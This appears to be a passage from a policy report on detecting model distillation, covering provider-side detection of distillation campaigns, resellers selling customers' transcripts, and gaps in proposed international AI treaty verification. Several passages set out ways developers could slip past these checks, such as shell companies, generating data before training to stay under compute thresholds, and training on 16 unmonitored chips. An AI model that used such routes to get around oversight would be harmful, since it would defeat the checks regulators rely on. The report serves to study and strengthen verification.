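Khilar also trained small students on the data each campaign would have collected. SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, initially solved 3.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Training on 1,000 MetaMathQA examples added 7.5 percentage points, 3,000 added 10.4 and 10,000 added 15.9. The monitor typically caught this campaign in its first week, when the distiller had about 1,640 answers, enough for a gain of roughly 8.8 points. At an assumed 500 tokens per exchange, those answers took about 0.8 million tokens to collect.

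A student that already has the skill may need even less data. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts, and using 900 prompts brought no further gain. Khilar attributes the gain to the model learning the answer format. Even an alarm raised after only a few hours would come too late to prevent such a gain.

Some campaigns escaped every detector, but none gave SmolLM2 more than 42% of the gain from the detectable campaign. This is weak evidence that escaping detection generally reduces the student's gain, because the experiment used one very small student, one maths test, and answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher.

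### What timing adds

Khilar's timing study uses only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. A distiller's software often shares a fixed number of workers among many accounts. Each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request, possibly from another account. The accounts therefore tend to take turns, while unrelated customers send requests independently of one another.

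The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts, for example from a content alarm. Given 20% of a pool's accounts, it ranked all other accounts by how well their activity fitted that of the known ones. After 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a random member above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time for four kinds of pool, but results for some other kinds were clearly weaker. Khilar tested this among 742 accounts on a live test system and among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in traffic from Chutes, a service that runs AI models for customers.

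One of the four pools represented a legitimate company that spread a single job queue across several of its own accounts. The method linked those accounts by timing just as well as it linked a distiller's. In the Chutes traffic, it also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to forward other people's requests. The timestamps could not show whether either group was connected to distillation.

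The same problem affects a more active test in Khilar's study of prompts. The provider slows a suspected group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work, but a legitimate team with backup accounts also set it off 82% to 98% of the time. Customers in a wrongly suspected group would have had slower service for up to twelve weeks.

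### Training data from other people's requests

A laboratory can also obtain a teacher's answers without sending any requests itself. Anthropic reports that resellers often secretly save their customers' exchanges with American models and sell them to laboratories. The vendors that sold transcripts to SenseTime had obtained them from applications and routing services that kept logs. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training.

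Saving a copy of customers' exchanges with Claude adds nothing to the tokens Anthropic counts if those customers would have used Claude anyway. Moonshot and DeepSeek did add traffic when they forwarded requests to Claude, because their customers had asked for other models, but the prompts still came from people doing ordinary work.

Ordinary work can produce a great deal of data. A reseller with 1,000 customers like the developer in the Claude Code log would handle 32 million requests and 20 billion output tokens in four weeks, as many as the Olmo 3 SFT set contains. Few customers are that active, so a reseller would need more than 1,000 to reach that total, and a laboratory using the data would have to discard much of it.

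A sale between two outside companies also doesn't appear in the provider's usage records. Anthropic may have learned of SenseTime's purchases because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

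## What an inspector would see under an agreement that permits inference

A developer that runs its own strong model can generate a distillation dataset without an API account. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, writing 20 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or seven minutes on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The most detailed limits in a 2025 draft agreement apply to training and don't count data generation. An inspector could watch the later training run, which works for large student models and large datasets. But fine-tuning a model on the s1K dataset takes only about 1/400 of the computing set as the draft's lowest threshold.

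An API provider can compare accounts with one another, but a developer's own distillation job has no account, invoice or rate limit, and it runs alongside all the inference that the agreement permits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a low feasibility rating to recognising workloads by the number of chips they use, because an inspected data centre has in effect one customer, who can split a large job into small ones that look innocuous.

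### From tokens to operations

Agreements on AI usually measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, and about six for each token it trains on. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many current models is a small part of the total. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses these standard estimates to add up the cost of distillation. For a dataset that the teacher writes before training starts, they give

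$$C_{\text{generation}} \approx 2 N_t D_t \qquad C_{\text{training}} \approx 6 N_s D_s,$$

where $N_t$ and $N_s$ are the active parameters of teacher and student, $D_t$ is the number of tokens the teacher processes, and $D_s$ is the number the student trains on, counted again for each pass through the data.

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It reaches only a fraction of that when generating text, because it spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The figures in the table are based on a chip running at 10% of its maximum rate and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters.

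| Workload | Tokens processed | Operations | H100-hours | Share of a 100,000-chip cluster's day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 0.3 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 170 | 0.007% |
| Olmo 3 SFT set, kept tokens only | 20 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 11,000 | 0.5% |
| Olmo 3 SFT set, with prompts and discarded answers | 30 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 17,000 | 0.7% |
| As large as the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns | 400 billion | 8 × 10²² | 220,000 | 9% |
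| As large as Alibaba's campaign | 3.8 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 million | 89% |

GPU utilisation is the weakest assumption. Generating the 14 billion tokens of OpenThoughts3 with QwQ-32B took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations and 22,000 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s, they ran at about 1% of their peak speed. A developer who generated text that inefficiently would need ten times the hours in the table.

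The last row is probably too high for a different reason, which is that it counts every token as new, but a server does little work for cached input. In the earlier estimate based on agent tasks, Alibaba's campaign contained about 165 billion tokens of new text. Processing those would take 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 4% of a day's work for the cluster.

Spread over a month, the 30-billion-token job would take up 0.02% of the cluster. An inspector who saw only the site's total use could not distinguish the job from ordinary changes in demand.

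### What the proposals count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing models. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating data changes no parameters, so it falls outside all three of the draft's thresholds.

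Two other documents are broader. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that also proposes limits on advanced AI, would cap the computing used to run models as well as to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have the clearest rule on synthetic data, though they interpret existing EU law rather than a treaty.

| Source | Threshold | Consequence | Does data generation count? |
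|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | Report | Yes, as operation of the teacher |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second | Ban | Yes, as operation of the teacher |
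| European Commission | 10²³ FLOP | Model probably counts as general-purpose | No |
| European Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model presumed to pose systemic risk | Yes, unless the data is public |

If the MIRI draft counted data generation, the Olmo-sized job would still fall below the draft's lowest threshold, but the Alibaba-sized job would exceed the limit on further training if all its tokens were new.

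The choice of what to count matters most when a developer discards most of what the model writes. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and the developer trains the same model once on the best 20 billion. Generating the attempts takes 6.4 × 10²² operations, and the training takes 3.8 × 10²¹. The MIRI draft counts only the training, which falls below the reporting threshold. If the model instead generated the attempts during reinforcement learning, which the draft lists as a kind of training run, those operations would presumably count too. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by generating the attempts first and training on them later.

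The European Commission closes that gap by asking providers to count discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Failed experiments in data generation don't count. Neither does data that anyone can download, so a developer could remove a dataset from the total by publishing it. Providers make the estimate themselves and are allowed an error of 30%. That may work for a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines, but rival states would want to check the figure. Even 7.6 × 10²³ operations is less than 8% of the threshold for systemic risk.

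The rate limits in *Keep the Future Human* would not single out a data-generation job either. Over 90 days, the Alibaba-sized job would average about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a tenth of the level that triggers a report. A widely used model might already exceed that level by serving customers, and the job would then be part of a larger reported total.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes an unresolved disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also later training and inference.

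### What different records would show

To find data generation, an inspector would have to distinguish outputs that the developer stores for training from outputs that it serves to customers. The same output can be both, because a developer can keep a copy of every answer it serves, along with the hidden reasoning that the customer never receives. This could produce a large dataset without generating extra tokens, so records of computing or token use would not reveal it.

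Where the developer does run a separate job, some records are more useful than others.

| Record | Can it separate stored outputs from served ones? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing or power use | No | How busy the site is |
| Token counts | No, though a job with long outputs may stand out | Sales volume and the mix of work |
| Network traffic out of the site | Partly, since it shows what left | Timing and size of transfers, and their content if inspectors can open them |
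| Sampled logs | Only if the content or the recorded destination gives the job away | Customers' prompts and the developer's research |
| Declared customers matched against billing | Yes for separate jobs, if the declarations are true | Customer names, prices and internal projects |

**Computing and power.** These records reveal the least confidential information. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the amount of computing without seeing proprietary information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw may also distinguish AI development from deployment. But generating data is inference, so its power draw would look like permitted use. The MIRI draft would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between chips, but this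 has the same problem. Slow connections prevent large-scale training but leave inference, and therefore data generation, largely unaffected.

Some of the controls in *Keep the Future Human* would license a fixed amount of inference at a time, possibly measured in tokens. A token meter could count input and output separately, which would help in a data centre that mostly runs coding agents, but it would not show who received the output.

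**Network traffic.** At about four bytes per token, a 20-billion-token dataset is 80 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a memory card or cross a 25-gigabit-per-second connection in 26 seconds. If the developer trains the student in the same cluster, the dataset never leaves it. An inspector could compare the number of tokens a model generated with the amount of text that left the building, but ordinary service also produces a large gap between the two, because hidden reasoning isn't sent to users.

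*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger check on what leaves a cluster. Taps on every cable into and out of the cluster would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. An auditor could later pick a transfer and require the developer to send the original data to a secure facility, which would compare it with the hash and check it for violations. The developer would reveal content only to that facility. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would be most useful if the agreement also required training and inference to happen in separate clusters, because a dataset would then have to pass through the taps to move between clusters.

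An inspector who samples logs first needs to know that they are genuine. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows certain details of the software and hardware can rerun a declared request and get exactly the same bits. This would expose a false log entry, but it would not show what a genuine request was for, because a maths problem produces the same answer whether a student or a data-generation script sent it.

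An inspector could fairly easily find a request from the Olmo workload. At the utilisation assumed above, the 100,000-chip cluster could process about 128 trillion tokens in a month, and the Olmo workload would be 0.023% of them. If all requests were about the same length, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 50% chance of including one from the workload, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance. The inspector would then have to distinguish it from evaluations and customers' homework, which would mean reading thousands of other people's prompts, some of which might contain medical or military information.

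**Customers and billing.** If an inspector set aside all requests from paying customers, a large amount of internal use would remain, including any separate data-generation job. In one month, Steinberger's three-person team, whose bill OpenAI covered, used 20 times as many tokens as the Olmo workload, though far fewer output tokens.

The developer could also set up a shell company and bill it for the job. To detect this, the inspector would have to investigate customers as well as count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Only two of the proposals would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, and this requirement would not apply to a developer using its own chips.

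### Watching the training run

The usual reply is that a stored dataset has no effect until somebody trains on it. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Large training runs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Under the draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

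Those inspectors would see the distillation dataset itself, regardless of how the developer obtained it. The dataset is far better evidence than anything in the inference records, but inspectors would see it only if the run is big enough. The next table shows how many training tokens a run needs to reach two of the draft's thresholds.

| Student's active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²² (monitoring) | Tokens to reach 10²³ (ban on further training) |
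|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 240 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 32 billion | 52 billion | 520 billion |
| 100 billion | 17 billion | 170 billion |

A developer could therefore train a 32-billion-parameter student on the whole Olmo 3 SFT set twice without reporting it. It could also train a student with 100 billion active parameters once on the 14 billion tokens of OpenThoughts3 without reporting it. The draft works much better against bigger efforts, since training the 100-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the limit.

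Training the student can also take less compute than generating its data. One pass through the Olmo set takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 2,200 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, while the assumed teacher needs at least 11,000 to write the set. Training is easier to recognise because it is a different kind of computation from inference, but there is less of it to find.

s1K is the hardest case. Even if the 16 GPUs in its 26-minute training run had been H100s working at their 16-bit peak throughout, they could have performed only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A threshold that low would apply to anyone who used a single H100 for seven hours.

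The draft also allows groups of up to 16 H100s to stay outside monitored facilities, so both the s1K run and a pass through the Olmo set could be done without inspectors watching. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using faster 8-bit arithmetic could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At that speed, the Olmo pass would take under three days.

Inspectors would be very unlikely to find so few chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones. Inspectors can trace many chips to their owners through sales records, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no known owner.

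Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think such small training runs probably pose little risk. They note that models trained with about 10²² operations have so far seemed harmless. That is reassuring about models trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned student keeps the abilities it gained from a much larger earlier run. Even the s1K run nearly doubled its student's AIME score.

The draft warns in general terms that a major advance in the use of inference or fine-tuning would threaten the agreement and its verification. It would therefore restrict research into such methods, and enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering instead of computing records.

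Better hardware could link a teacher's outputs to a student's training when both happen inside monitored facilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each result, recording how much computing went into it. The receipts could also include hashes of the training data. An auditor could then compare a student's training data with the outputs of a monitored teacher, and add the computing used to generate those outputs to the student's total. This would not cover a student trained on 16 unmonitored chips, and the s1K dataset is only about 20 megabytes of text, small enough to email.
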